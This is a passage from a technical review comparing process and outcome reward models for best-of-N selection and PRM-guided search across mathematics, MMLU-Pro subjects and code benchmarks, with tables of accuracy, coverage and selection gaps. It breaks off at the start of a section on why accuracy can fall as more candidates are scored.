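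| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Selected accuracy, method with the largest gain | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| Selection gap | 42.4 points | 57.0 points |

With 100 times as much computation, the model produced correct answers to about 20 more of the 128 problems, but the selection method chose a correct answer for only about one of those.

This is the most striking result for the ceiling view, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about PRMs. ArmoRM is a general-purpose reward model that scores whole responses, so a PRM trained on mathematics might do better. Coverage at 10,000 samples also overstates how many problems have a soundly reasoned solution to pick. Brown and colleagues report that Pythia-160M gets 0.27% of MATH problems right in one try but reaches 57% coverage in 10,000 tries. Such a small model is unlikely to be able to do competition mathematics,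 so many of those successes are probably lucky final answers that a good PRM should reject.

Brown and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from sound reasoning by hand-grading 105 of the 8B model's correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems. More than 90% had sound reasoning. Even on problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and 3 of the other 4 came from a problem with a wrong answer key. So the GSM8K samples did include sound solutions for the reward model to pick. They didn't check MATH, where luck may explain part of the 57-point gap.

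*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of both majority voting and reward-weighted voting converges to a fixed limit as samples accumulate. Suppose 30% of a generator's solutions to a problem reach the same wrong answer, with an average score of 0.5, and 10% reach the right answer, with an average score of 0.9. The wrong answer then receives an average of 0.15 in weighted votes per sample, and the right answer 0.09. The right answer will sometimes win by chance with a handful of samples but almost never with thousands, so extra compute makes a correct result on this problem less likely.

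The theorem also applies to the longest rising curve in the optimistic case, which Sun and colleagues obtained with weighted voting over up to 1,024 samples. That curve has to flatten too, although the theorem doesn't give the number of samples needed. The accuracy at which it levels off depends on the reward model, and is higher than with plain majority voting as long as correct solutions get higher scores on average.

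### Weak and strong generators

More recent evidence comes from actual PRMs. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, compared six ways of training a PRM, including their own, called LCA, which learns step scores from final-answer labels alone. They trained the PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the Math-Shepherd data and tested best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, so the questions were familiar. This table gives selected accuracy for the weakest and the strongest of the three generators:

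| Selection method | Mistral-7B, N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 64 | Qwen2.5-7B, N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 18.2 | 21.0 | 22.8 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| ImplicitPRM | 19.0 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 70.4 | 68.2 | 69.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 24.6 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| SCAN | 26.4 | 31.0 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| OmegaPRM | 13.4 | 15.2 | 17.2 | 66.2 | 68.0 | 68.4 |
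| PQM | 21.8 | 27.0 | 28.8 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 70.4 |
| LCA | 25.0 | 31.2 | 35.4 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

With the Mistral generator, five of the six PRMs were still improving at 64 samples, and LCA gained 10.4 points between 8 and 64 samples. The sixth, ImplicitPRM, got slightly worse each time the number of samples increased, while majority voting over the same solutions improved. With Qwen2.5-7B, no PRM gained more than 2.4 points between 8 and 64 samples. Three of the six scored the same at 64 as at 32, and five scored below majority voting at 64. With the third generator, Llama-3.1-8B, gains from 8 to 64 samples fell in between, at 2.2 to 8.4 points.

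The curves for Qwen are probably flat because the PRMs missed correct answers among the samples, rather than because the samples lacked them. Jia and colleagues don't report coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, but She and colleagues measured 88.8% on the same test set with only eight samples from this generator. Their setup produced higher accuracy overall, so the figure doesn't transfer exactly, but coverage in Jia and colleagues' tests was probably still well above 71%. One plausible reason the PRMs missed correct answers is that a strong generator gets the easy problems right on the first try, so the PRM can help only on problems where wrong solutions are common and look convincing. If so, a PRM of fixed quality will add less as generators improve.

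Differences of a point or two in this table mean little, because with 500 problems the standard error of each score near 70% is about two points. LCA's lead over majority voting with Qwen at N = 64 is four problems. The plateau is well supported because it appears with all six PRMs, but the small dips with Qwen could be noise.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for declines and found few. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the accuracy curves had a statistically supported decline by 256 answers. When the question was removed from the input, one reward model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 4 answers and was 6.0 points lower at 256. In a broader public collection with 32 answers per question, statistically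 supported declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

Gui and colleagues tested outcome reward models, so their result may not carry over to PRMs. It also doesn't contradict Cobbe and colleagues, who found that accuracy peaked at 400 samples, beyond the range Gui and colleagues tested. On familiar mathematics, though, best-of-N accuracy seems to level off within the first few hundred samples much more often than it falls.

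### Guided search on easy and hard problems

Guided search uses the PRM's scores at every step, so errors in those scores should reduce accuracy more. Snell and colleagues tested this on MATH with a PaLM 2 generator and a PRM trained on that generator's own solutions. They drew 2,048 samples per test question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the generator got them right. They compared beam search with weighted best-of-N at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 solutions.

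On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew, whereas best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made meaningful progress at any budget. Over the whole test set, beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets but fell behind it at large ones.

Search reduced accuracy on the easy questions. Snell and colleagues' explanation is that the PRM already judges most solutions to these questions correctly, so searching harder mainly amplifies whatever irrelevant features the PRM has learned to reward. On harder questions, the generator seldom finds a correct solution unaided, so even imperfect guidance helps. Some of their examples of over-optimised solutions are padded with repetitive steps that add no information, and others are only one or two steps long. They also tried lookahead search, which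 writes a few steps ahead before scoring a partial solution, but it generally did worse than the other methods with the same amount of compute.

The results therefore suggest that the PRM limits gains on easy questions, while the generator limits them on the hardest ones because it produces hardly any correct solutions to select. They don't support a simple rule that gains fade as problems get harder. For the hardest questions, Snell and colleagues found it more effective to spend the computation on pretraining a model about 14 times larger.

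PaLM 2 is an old model, but according to the published version, two later groups reproduced the main findings with Llama and Qwen models and on other tests, including AIME 2024. None of this involved unfamiliar problems, since the PRM had trained on MATH questions of every difficulty.

### Training without one level of difficulty

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested difficulty and unfamiliarity separately. In two experiments, they removed either all level 4 or all level 5 (the hardest) problems from the MATH training data and tested on the removed level. They could compare each result with that of models trained on all five levels.

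They used beam search with two kinds of judge, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels and an outcome value model (OVM), which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. The OVM's training labels record only whether each full solution was right. At each step the judge scored eight candidates for every solution the search would return, so a search returning 32 solutions kept the best 32 of 256.

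Yu and colleagues compared search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes the same number of complete solutions independently, without a judge. They counted a problem as solved if any returned solution was correct. The table shows the coverage of search (the share of problems solved) minus the coverage of repeated sampling, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the generator.

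| Test problems | OVM, 1 solution returned | OVM, 32 returned | PRM, 1 solution returned | PRM, 32 returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
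| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search beat repeated sampling in every comparison when the system returned one solution, but lost in all of them when it returned 32, and by much more on hard problems than on easy ones. On MATH as a whole, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at a sample size of only 4. The same reversal occurred on GSM8K, where search with 32 solutions trailed repeated sampling by about 10 points with the OVM and 5 with the PRM.

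Yu and colleagues conclude that the problem is worse on out-of-distribution questions. The table supports this for the OVM. Leaving a level out of training increased the OVM's loss at 32 solutions by 6.5 points on level 4 and 8.9 points on level 5, but increased the PRM's loss by only 2.3 and 1.3 points. With all levels in training, the PRM's loss was 26.2 points larger on level 5 than on level 1, so most of its trouble came from the difficulty of the problems rather than from the missing training level.

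The shift was mild because the held-out problems still came from MATH, and when level 4 was held out, the models had trained on both easier and harder problems. The generator also trained without the held-out level, so the experiment changed both the solutions and the model that judged them. The PRM was weak to begin with, so its accuracy had less room to fall on unfamiliar problems. Yu and colleagues found the Math-Shepherd data noisy, with labels missing from some steps, and suspect that this partly explains why the PRM did worse than the OVM.

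### Correct solutions lost during search

A bigger complication is that Yu and colleagues measured coverage rather than the accuracy of the selected answer. Coverage is the right measure when something can identify a correct solution with certainty, as a proof checker can for a formal proof. For an ordinary mathematics question, a person or model still has to choose among the 32 solutions, and the pool with higher coverage doesn't always lead to the better choice.

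The 40-point losses in the table are losses in coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, and don't mean that a user would see accuracy fall by 40 points. Suppose repeated sampling produces 1 correct solution out of 32 on each of two problems, while search produces 20 on the first and none on the second. Repeated sampling then has 100% coverage and search has 50%. But majority voting would probably get the first problem right using the search results, and might well get both wrong using the repeated samples. Search also tends to return related solutions, since many of the ones it keeps can share an opening, and this lowers coverage even if the judge is reasonably good.

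The comparison also gives search an advantage, because search writes about eight times as many steps as repeated sampling to return the same number of solutions. With equal computation, repeated sampling could have made several times as many attempts, and its coverage would have been even higher.

Yu and colleagues gathered more direct evidence that the judge caused the failures. They completed each partial solution from failed searches 16 times (4 times on GSM8K) and counted it as valid if at least one completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed OVM-guided searches, the generator had produced valid partial solutions, but the OVM had ranked them too low and the search had dropped them all. These figures may be somewhat too high, because a flawed partial solution can lead to the right answer by luck in one of 16 tries. The failures were concentrated where few candidates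 were valid, which is typical of hard problems.

They also varied the number of candidates for the first step alone, up to 256, and checked whether the judge kept at least one valid candidate. With more candidates, more problems had a valid one, but the judge's success rate barely improved, stayed flat or fell. This test is close to best-of-N applied to a single step, so it supports the ceiling view more directly than the coverage results do.

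*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports a similar result for final accuracy with a better PRM. The paper tests a greedy search that generates several candidates for the next step and keeps the one with the highest PRM score. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 more than tripled the number of generated tokens, while average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 71.2%.

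### One PRM on 23 test sets

Cinquin and colleagues tested the greedy search as part of a broad comparison of search methods with best-of-N. They used one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the matching 7-billion-parameter PRM on 23 sets of mainly mathematical problems. The PRM had been trained on problems from two of the sets, GSM8K and MATH. The other 21 were new to it and ranged from primary-school arithmetic to Olympiad problems.

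| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best-of-8, last step's score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search, 4 beams | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Coverage at 8 | 79.8% | 82 |

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial solutions. It repeatedly picks a promising branch, completes the solution, scores it with the PRM and updates the average scores along the branch. Neither this method nor beam search was significantly better than best-of-8, though both used far more compute. Best-of-8 beat majority voting by 1.3 points, a small but statistically significant difference, and was 7.1 points below coverage.

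The average slightly understates how well Monte Carlo tree search performed. On one set, the science and mathematics questions of the MMLU exam collection, it scored 31.7%, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, it would have averaged 73.0%, compared with 72.6% for best-of-8. That is still only a 0.4-point gain for eleven times as many tokens.

Search may help on the hardest contests, as it did on Snell and colleagues' moderately hard questions. Across AIME 2024 and 2025, Monte Carlo tree search solved 15 problems and best-of-8 solved 9. On the 2024 contest, tree search solved more problems than had a correct answer anywhere among eight independent samples, so it found correct answers that best-of-8 could not have selected. But each contest has only 30 questions, so this is weak evidence.

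The study used only one generator and one PRM. It shows that a fairly strong PRM already missed many correct solutions in best-of-N with eight samples per problem, but it can't show where accuracy would level off as N grows. The result also depends on the PRM. Beam search did 5.6% better on average with a newer PRM, from *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, than with the Qwen2.5-Math PRM.

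To find out why search did no better, Cinquin and colleagues measured the correlation between the PRM's scores and whether the solution ended in a correct answer. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier, which they take as a sign that the PRM is unreliable on early steps. Some of the drop is unavoidable, though, because even a perfect judge of the early steps couldn't fully predict whether a solution would go wrong later. Either way, guided search has to discard partial solutions when their scores are least informative about the final answer.

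They also found that the correlation was lower on the unfamiliar sets than on GSM8K and MATH taken together. The individual sets tell a more complicated story:

| Test set | Correlation of last-step score with correctness | Majority of 8 | Best-of-8 | Coverage at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (familiar) | 0.71 | 87.0% | 88.2% | 92.3% |
| GSM8K (familiar) | 0.56 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 0.67 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
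| AIME 2024 | 0.62 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.49 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 0.57 | 44.7% | 48.4% | 61.9% |
| Minerva Math | 0.35 | 41.5% | 39.3% | 48.9% |
| AQuA | 0.31 | 78.0% | 76.0% | 94.1% |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 0.36 | 72.9% | 74.0% | 90.2% |

The PRM's scores were about as informative on AMC, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench as on GSM8K, even though those problems are much harder. The low correlations in the table are on sets that differ in type from the training data. Minerva Math has undergraduate science and mathematics questions, while AQuA and the MMLU questions are multiple-choice. On Minerva Math and AQuA, selecting answers with the PRM did worse than majority voting.

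Neither measure isolates the effect of unfamiliarity. The correlation also depends on how many of the solutions are correct, so it can't be compared exactly across sets. Coverage on the multiple-choice sets includes lucky guesses, which makes their selection gaps look larger than they are. Even so, the pattern fits Yu and colleagues' finding that leaving a level of difficulty out of their PRM's training made little difference. For a PRM trained on mathematics, a new kind of question may be a bigger problem than a harder one.

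## The view that step-by-step scoring is the wrong tool outside mathematics

Most of the evidence that PRMs choose answers better than ORMs comes from mathematics. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tabulates nine direct comparisons, all on GSM8K or MATH. A third group of researchers doubts that the advantage holds in other subjects, and thinks a reward model for law, medicine or history should judge the solution as a whole. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view.

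### Four reward models on 14 subjects

Lee and colleagues trained discriminative and generative versions of an outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM), all from the same base model. The discriminative versions output scores directly, and the PRM's lowest step score becomes the solution's score. The generative versions write a check that ends with "yes" or "no", and the solution's score is the probability of "yes", averaged over ten checks. The generative PRM checks each step in order, stops at the first one it judges wrong, and answers "yes" only if every step passes.

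In mathematics, where the models were trained on PRM800K, the results matched earlier work. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM. Both generative models beat the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

For the main experiment, the training questions came from MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level questions with up to ten answer options in 14 subjects, from law and history to engineering and mathematics. The reward models had 14 billion parameters and trained on solutions to 5,750 questions. The test used 2,063 other questions from the same subjects and five generators. This table gives the accuracy of best-of-16:

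| Generator | One sample | Majority of 16 | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

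The generative ORM beat the runner-up by 2 to 5 points with every generator. The two discriminative models were always within a point of each other, so the discriminative PRM no longer had the advantage it showed in mathematics. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which seems too harsh at this sample size. It trailed the discriminative ORM by at most 1.5 points and beat both discriminative models with two of the five generators.

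It did do worse with few samples, as the full curves for Llama-3.1-8B show:

| Samples | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 61.7 |
| 4 | 54.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 58.9 | 71.6 |
| 8 | 56.3 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 67.6 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| 16 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |

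All four accuracy curves were still rising at 16 samples. Going from 8 to 16 samples added 2.4 points with each generative model but only about 1 point with the discriminative ones. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the discriminative curves were flat between 8 and 16 samples, while both generative curves still rose a little. In these results, continued gains in accuracy depend more on whether the reward model writes out its reasoning than on whether it scores steps.

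Blind guessing among ten options would reach 81% coverage in 16 tries, so the large gap to coverage may partly reflect lucky guesses. The comparison also fixes the number of samples rather than the computation. The generative ORM took about 0.057 seconds per solution and the discriminative models 0.0005 seconds, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

All four reward models had trained on every subject in this test, so it doesn't measure domain shift. Lee and colleagues came closer to measuring it by testing the same models on GPQA-Diamond, the medical exam questions of MedQA and the law exams of LEXam, again with 16 samples. The generative ORM did best on GPQA. On the medical and legal questions, both generative models clearly beat the discriminative ones. Between those two, the ORM beat the PRM on SmolLM3's solutions and roughly tied with it on Gemma's. The shift is still moderate, because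 MMLU-Pro also has health and law questions.

### Errors that add up over long solutions

Lee and colleagues give two reasons why step scoring should fail on long solutions. One is that a PRM makes some error on every step. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct given that all earlier steps are, and $\hat u_t$ the PRM's estimate. The probability that the whole solution is correct is the product of the $u_t$, and the PRM estimates it by multiplying the $\hat u_t$. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, so the total error over $T$ steps is

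$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log\hat u_t-\log u_t\big).$$

Errors on different steps could cancel out, so the proof limits how far they can. It assumes that the random part of the step errors has an average variance of at least $\sigma^2$, that errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and that the covariance of closer ones never falls below $-\rho$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\ \ge\ (\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T,$$

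which grows with the number of steps as long as $\sigma^2>2k\rho$. For example, if the errors are independent, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical total error is 0.22 after 5 steps and 0.45 after 20. The product is then off by a factor of about 1.25 for the short solution and 1.56 for the long one. For a generative PRM the bound is worse, since sampling the written check adds noise at each step.

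For ORMs, Lee and colleagues prove that the error stays below a constant however long the solution is. But they assume that the variance of an ORM's error doesn't depend on length. An ORM has to read the same long solution and could easily make more mistakes on it.

The theorem also covers PRMs that multiply their step scores, whereas the PRM in the main experiment took the minimum. When the researchers compared rules using Llama-3.1-8B and 16 samples, the product and the minimum both gave 64.9%, and the last step's score gave 64.2%. If multiplied errors were the main problem, the last-step rule should have done better than the product because it doesn't multiply scores.

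The measurements support the claim about length better than the theorem does. When Lee and colleagues grouped solutions by number of steps, both PRMs got worse, relative to the ORMs, at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones as solutions grew longer. Across subjects, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting was smaller where solutions were longer (a correlation of −0.61), while the discriminative PRM's gain was almost unrelated to length (−0.06). The ORMs' correlations were positive, at 0.32 and 0.40. With only 14 subjects, the generative PRM's correlation is the only one that would rarely arise by chance.

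### Solutions that go wrong and recover

The other reason is that a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. PRM training usually uses a solution only up to its first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too, so the PRM is never trained on steps where a solution recovers. Reasoning models often correct their own errors, and a PRM that takes the minimum step score will give such a solution a low score even if its final answer is right.

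Lee and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. About 15% of the solutions reached the right answer despite a wrong step, and both kinds of PRM did especially badly on these. Increasing the reward models' size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, possibly because larger PRMs learn the no-recovery assumption more thoroughly.

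An ORM might do well here just by recognising the right answer. To check, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and left the ending unchanged. The ORMs' performance dropped sharply, so their scores do depend on the reasoning.

But some of these solutions reach the right answer by luck rather than by a real recovery, and a PRM should reject those. The flaw also exists in mathematics, where the discriminative PRM still beat the discriminative ORM. It could explain the different result on MMLU-Pro only if recoveries are more common there or if mishandling them hurts accuracy more. Lee and colleagues couldn't measure this because MMLU-Pro has no human step labels.

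### Noisy labels and filtered training data

The step labels were also less accurate than the outcome labels. Outcome labels on MMLU-Pro come from the answer key, so they correctly record whether the final answer was right. The step labels came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had produced them for their own reward model in *VersaPRM*. After checking 90 solutions by hand, they estimated that about 75% of solutions were labelled correctly.

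Lee and colleagues tested the effect of noise by flipping some of the human step labels in PRM800K before training. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to the flipped labels, and the generative PRM was much less so. In a separate test on MMLU-Pro, they replaced about 60% of the step labels with new ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The discriminative PRM's best-of-16 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the discriminative ORM. The one-point gain is small, but it suggests that bad labels partly caused the tie between the discriminative PRM and ORM.

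The generative PRM has a different problem, which starts with its training examples. Another language model, QwQ-32B, writes sample checks of each solution, and the researchers keep only the checks whose verdicts agree with the labels, a method called consensus filtering. Only the final verdict has to agree for a generative ORM, but a generative PRM needs every verdict up to the first error to agree, which is much harder for long solutions. If the checker agrees with each label 90% of the time, 59% of the checks of five-step solutions are kept, but only 12% of those with twenty steps.

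Only 28% of the generative PRM's checks were kept for training, and 13.5% in engineering, compared with 51% of the generative ORM's. As a result, the PRM trained on fewer examples (94,156 against 171,780) and on shorter solutions than those in the test set. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch in length with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average number of steps they would have to add to or remove from the training solutions to match the test set. The distance was 0.5 for the ORM and 3.1 for the PRM, and the PRM gained less over majority voting in subjects with a larger mismatch.

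But a looser filter that reduced the mismatch to 2.0 raised best-of-16 accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.8%. Either the remaining mismatch causes most of the loss in accuracy, or the length of the training solutions isn't the main reason the generative PRM fell behind.

### VersaPRM and the case for better training data

Zeng and colleagues blame the training data. They took five PRMs trained only on mathematics and used them for weighted voting over 16 MMLU-Pro solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Then they trained VersaPRM on step labels from all 14 subjects. The table shows the gain over majority voting in percentage points:

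| Subject | Majority voting | Five mathematics-only PRMs | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 to +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.3 to +3.3 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +0.5 to +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Computer science | 55.8% | +0.3 to +1.1 | +2.8 |
| Engineering | 51.7% | −1.0 to +1.5 | +3.6 |
| Business | 61.3% | +0.6 to +1.7 | +3.2 |
| Economics | 62.0% | +0.3 to +0.7 | +2.3 |
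| Biology | 75.4% | −0.2 to +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Health | 63.4% | −0.4 to +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | −0.1 to +0.7 | +2.9 |
| Law | 35.9% | −0.2 to +1.3 | +7.9 |
| History | 49.2% | −0.2 to +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.3 to +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Other | 55.5% | −0.1 to +1.5 | +3.5 |
| All | 57.2% | +0.4 to +1.0 | +4.1 |

(The paper's abstract credits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with a gain of 1.3 points in law, but the detailed results give it 0.35 and give the 1.3 to Math-Shepherd.)

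With weighted voting, the mathematics-only PRMs helped in mathematics and physics, somewhat in chemistry, and hardly at all in the humanities. Weighted voting hides some of their weakness, because it turns back into majority voting when a PRM's scores are uninformative. With plain best-of-N, the mathematics-only PRMs did not beat majority voting outside mathematics, even in related subjects such as physics, whereas VersaPRM beat it in every group of subjects. No subject had more than 150 test questions, so the smaller differences, such as the gain of about two questions in history, mean little.

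Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the new data by reading each solution and identifying the first bad step. Liu and colleagues list the total cost of the data as under $100. The model relied on a prompt that included the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. Human checkers agreed with 83% of the "fully correct" labels it produced this way, but without the answer and definitions, the model accepted only 7% of the solutions it had given that label.

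VersaPRM might have learned only what MMLU-Pro questions look like. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on only their mathematics questions and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The second did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics too, so the variety of subjects mattered. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), adding step labels derived from formal planning problems improved PRMs on reasoning tests beyond mathematics, which gives some further support to the data explanation.

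VersaPRM still doesn't show that a PRM works on unfamiliar subjects, because it removes the domain shift by adding training data on the subjects in the test. Zeng and colleagues also didn't train an ORM on the same solutions, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the step labels.

Lee and colleagues made that comparison, using the same training data and much of the same code. Their discriminative PRM beat majority voting by 7.3 points with Llama-3.1-8B, which confirms that step scoring can work outside mathematics, but their discriminative ORM gained just as much. Both models got much worse when trained on one subject at a time, and the ORM lost slightly more. Zeng and colleagues therefore seem to be right that broad training data matters, but step labels of this quality added no further benefit, as Lee and colleagues argue.

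### From mathematics to programming

Programming gives a more favorable picture of PRMs trained on mathematics. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematics and another on code, then used both to choose programs. These are average accuracies over four programming test sets, worked out from their results:

| Generator | Samples | One sample | Majority voting | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
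|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 4 | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM won eight of the twelve pairings of generator and test set, lost two to the code PRM, and tied two. Its average lead over majority voting fell from 4.7 points with the weakest generator to 1.1 with QwQ, although there were also fewer QwQ samples to choose from.

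Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs transfer well from mathematics to code. The result could also mean that their code PRM was poor. A language model labelled its training data, while the mathematics data included human labels from PRM800K and was filtered to keep only steps on which several models agreed. Both PRMs also started from a large general model that could already write code, so mathematics training may only have taught it to apply that ability to scoring. The majority-voting baseline is also weak, because two correct programs seldom match word for word and so are rarely counted as the same answer.

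To look for a shared pattern, Chen and colleagues compared how strongly different responses activated the weights of a reference model. The mathematics and code responses that the PRM selected were more similar to each other than unselected ones were (31.0 against 26.8). In one of their examples, the PRM gave higher scores to responses in which the generator rethinks its approach. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that PRMs penalise recoveries, but it is only one example.

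They also compared search methods, but only on mathematics. With the same generation budget, Monte Carlo tree search was the most accurate, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When they limited running time instead, best-of-N was the most accurate at short limits, but tree search overtook it at longer ones. Cinquin and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant advantage for tree search over best-of-8. Neither result shows whether a mathematics PRM can guide a search for programs.

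An older experiment was less encouraging for code and science. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained PRMs and ORMs with 9 and 32 billion parameters on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. Only the mathematics solutions had step labels, so the PRMs learned from outcomes on everything else. With best-of-64, the PRM beat the ORM on MATH at both sizes. On LiveCodeBench, the PRM beat the ORM at 9B but did worse at 32B, and on GPQA the results were reversed.

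Hou and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of samples, using two generators. Accuracy rose on MATH and GSM8K, but some GPQA and LiveCodeBench curves fell. The 9B PRM did worst on GPQA, where selecting from more samples tended to reduce accuracy with both generators. Hou and colleagues suspect that noise in the reward model's scores is the cause. Some ORM results were also erratic, so step labels can't explain all the declines.

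### Whether the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the studies trained and measured:

| Study | Source of step labels | Size of reward model | Samples | Result outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, mathematics-only PRMs | Mathematics | 7–8B | 16 | Little gain over majority voting |
| Zeng and colleagues, VersaPRM | 14 subjects | 8B | 16 | Gain in every subject |
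| Lee and colleagues | 14 subjects | 14B | 1–16 | PRMs beat majority voting but not the best ORM |
| Chen and colleagues | Mathematics or code | 72B | 4 or 8 | Mathematics PRM about equal to code PRM |
| Hou and colleagues | Mathematics | 9B and 32B | Up to 64 | Mixed, with some falling curves |

Liu and colleagues also conclude that mathematics PRMs transfer to physics and chemistry but not to psychology or history. Their figures for each subject come from Zeng and colleagues, so their conclusion is not a second confirmation.

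The sharpest contrast is between the mathematics-only PRMs that barely helped on MMLU-Pro and the one that helped with code. The results differ partly because majority voting had already raised Llama-3.1-8B from about 50% to 57% on MMLU-Pro, which left less for the PRM to add, while voting on programs added only 1 to 3 points. The PRM used for code was also about nine times as large as those of Zeng and colleagues, and checking a program is more like checking a calculation than checking a legal argument is. A law question may depend on a rule the reward model has never learned, and a logical step can still misstate that rule.

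Solution length probably explains less. The training solutions on MMLU-Pro are typically short, averaging about six labelled steps, counting up to the first error. Length may matter more for current reasoning models, whose solutions are much longer and contain more corrections. Zeng and colleagues tried VersaPRM on law solutions from one such model, DeepSeek-R1, and found a slight improvement over majority voting with 16 samples.

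Some subjects are also hard for every kind of reward model. The PRM in *GPRM* (2026) scored 0.71 on MATH but only 0.58 on GPQA in a benchmark that tests whether reward models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Six general-purpose reward models scored between 0.53 and 0.59 on the same GPQA questions, so a low score there doesn't show that step scoring in particular has failed.

To separate the effect of step scoring from that of training data, researchers would have to train a PRM and an ORM on the same mathematics solutions, with labels of similar quality, and plot the accuracy of both on law or biology as the number of samples grows. Hou and colleagues came closest, but they also trained their models on code and chat. Lee and colleagues had a matched PRM and ORM, but trained them on every subject in the main test and stopped at 16 samples.

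## Why accuracy can fall as more candidates are scored

In the experiments so far, the accuracy of the selected answer has sometimes risen with the number of samples, sometimes levelled off and sometimes fallen. The calculations below show how each pattern arises. They start with a single problem, which the generator solves with probability $p$ per sample, and each calculation uses a more realistic judge than the one before.

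### A judge that only accepts or rejects

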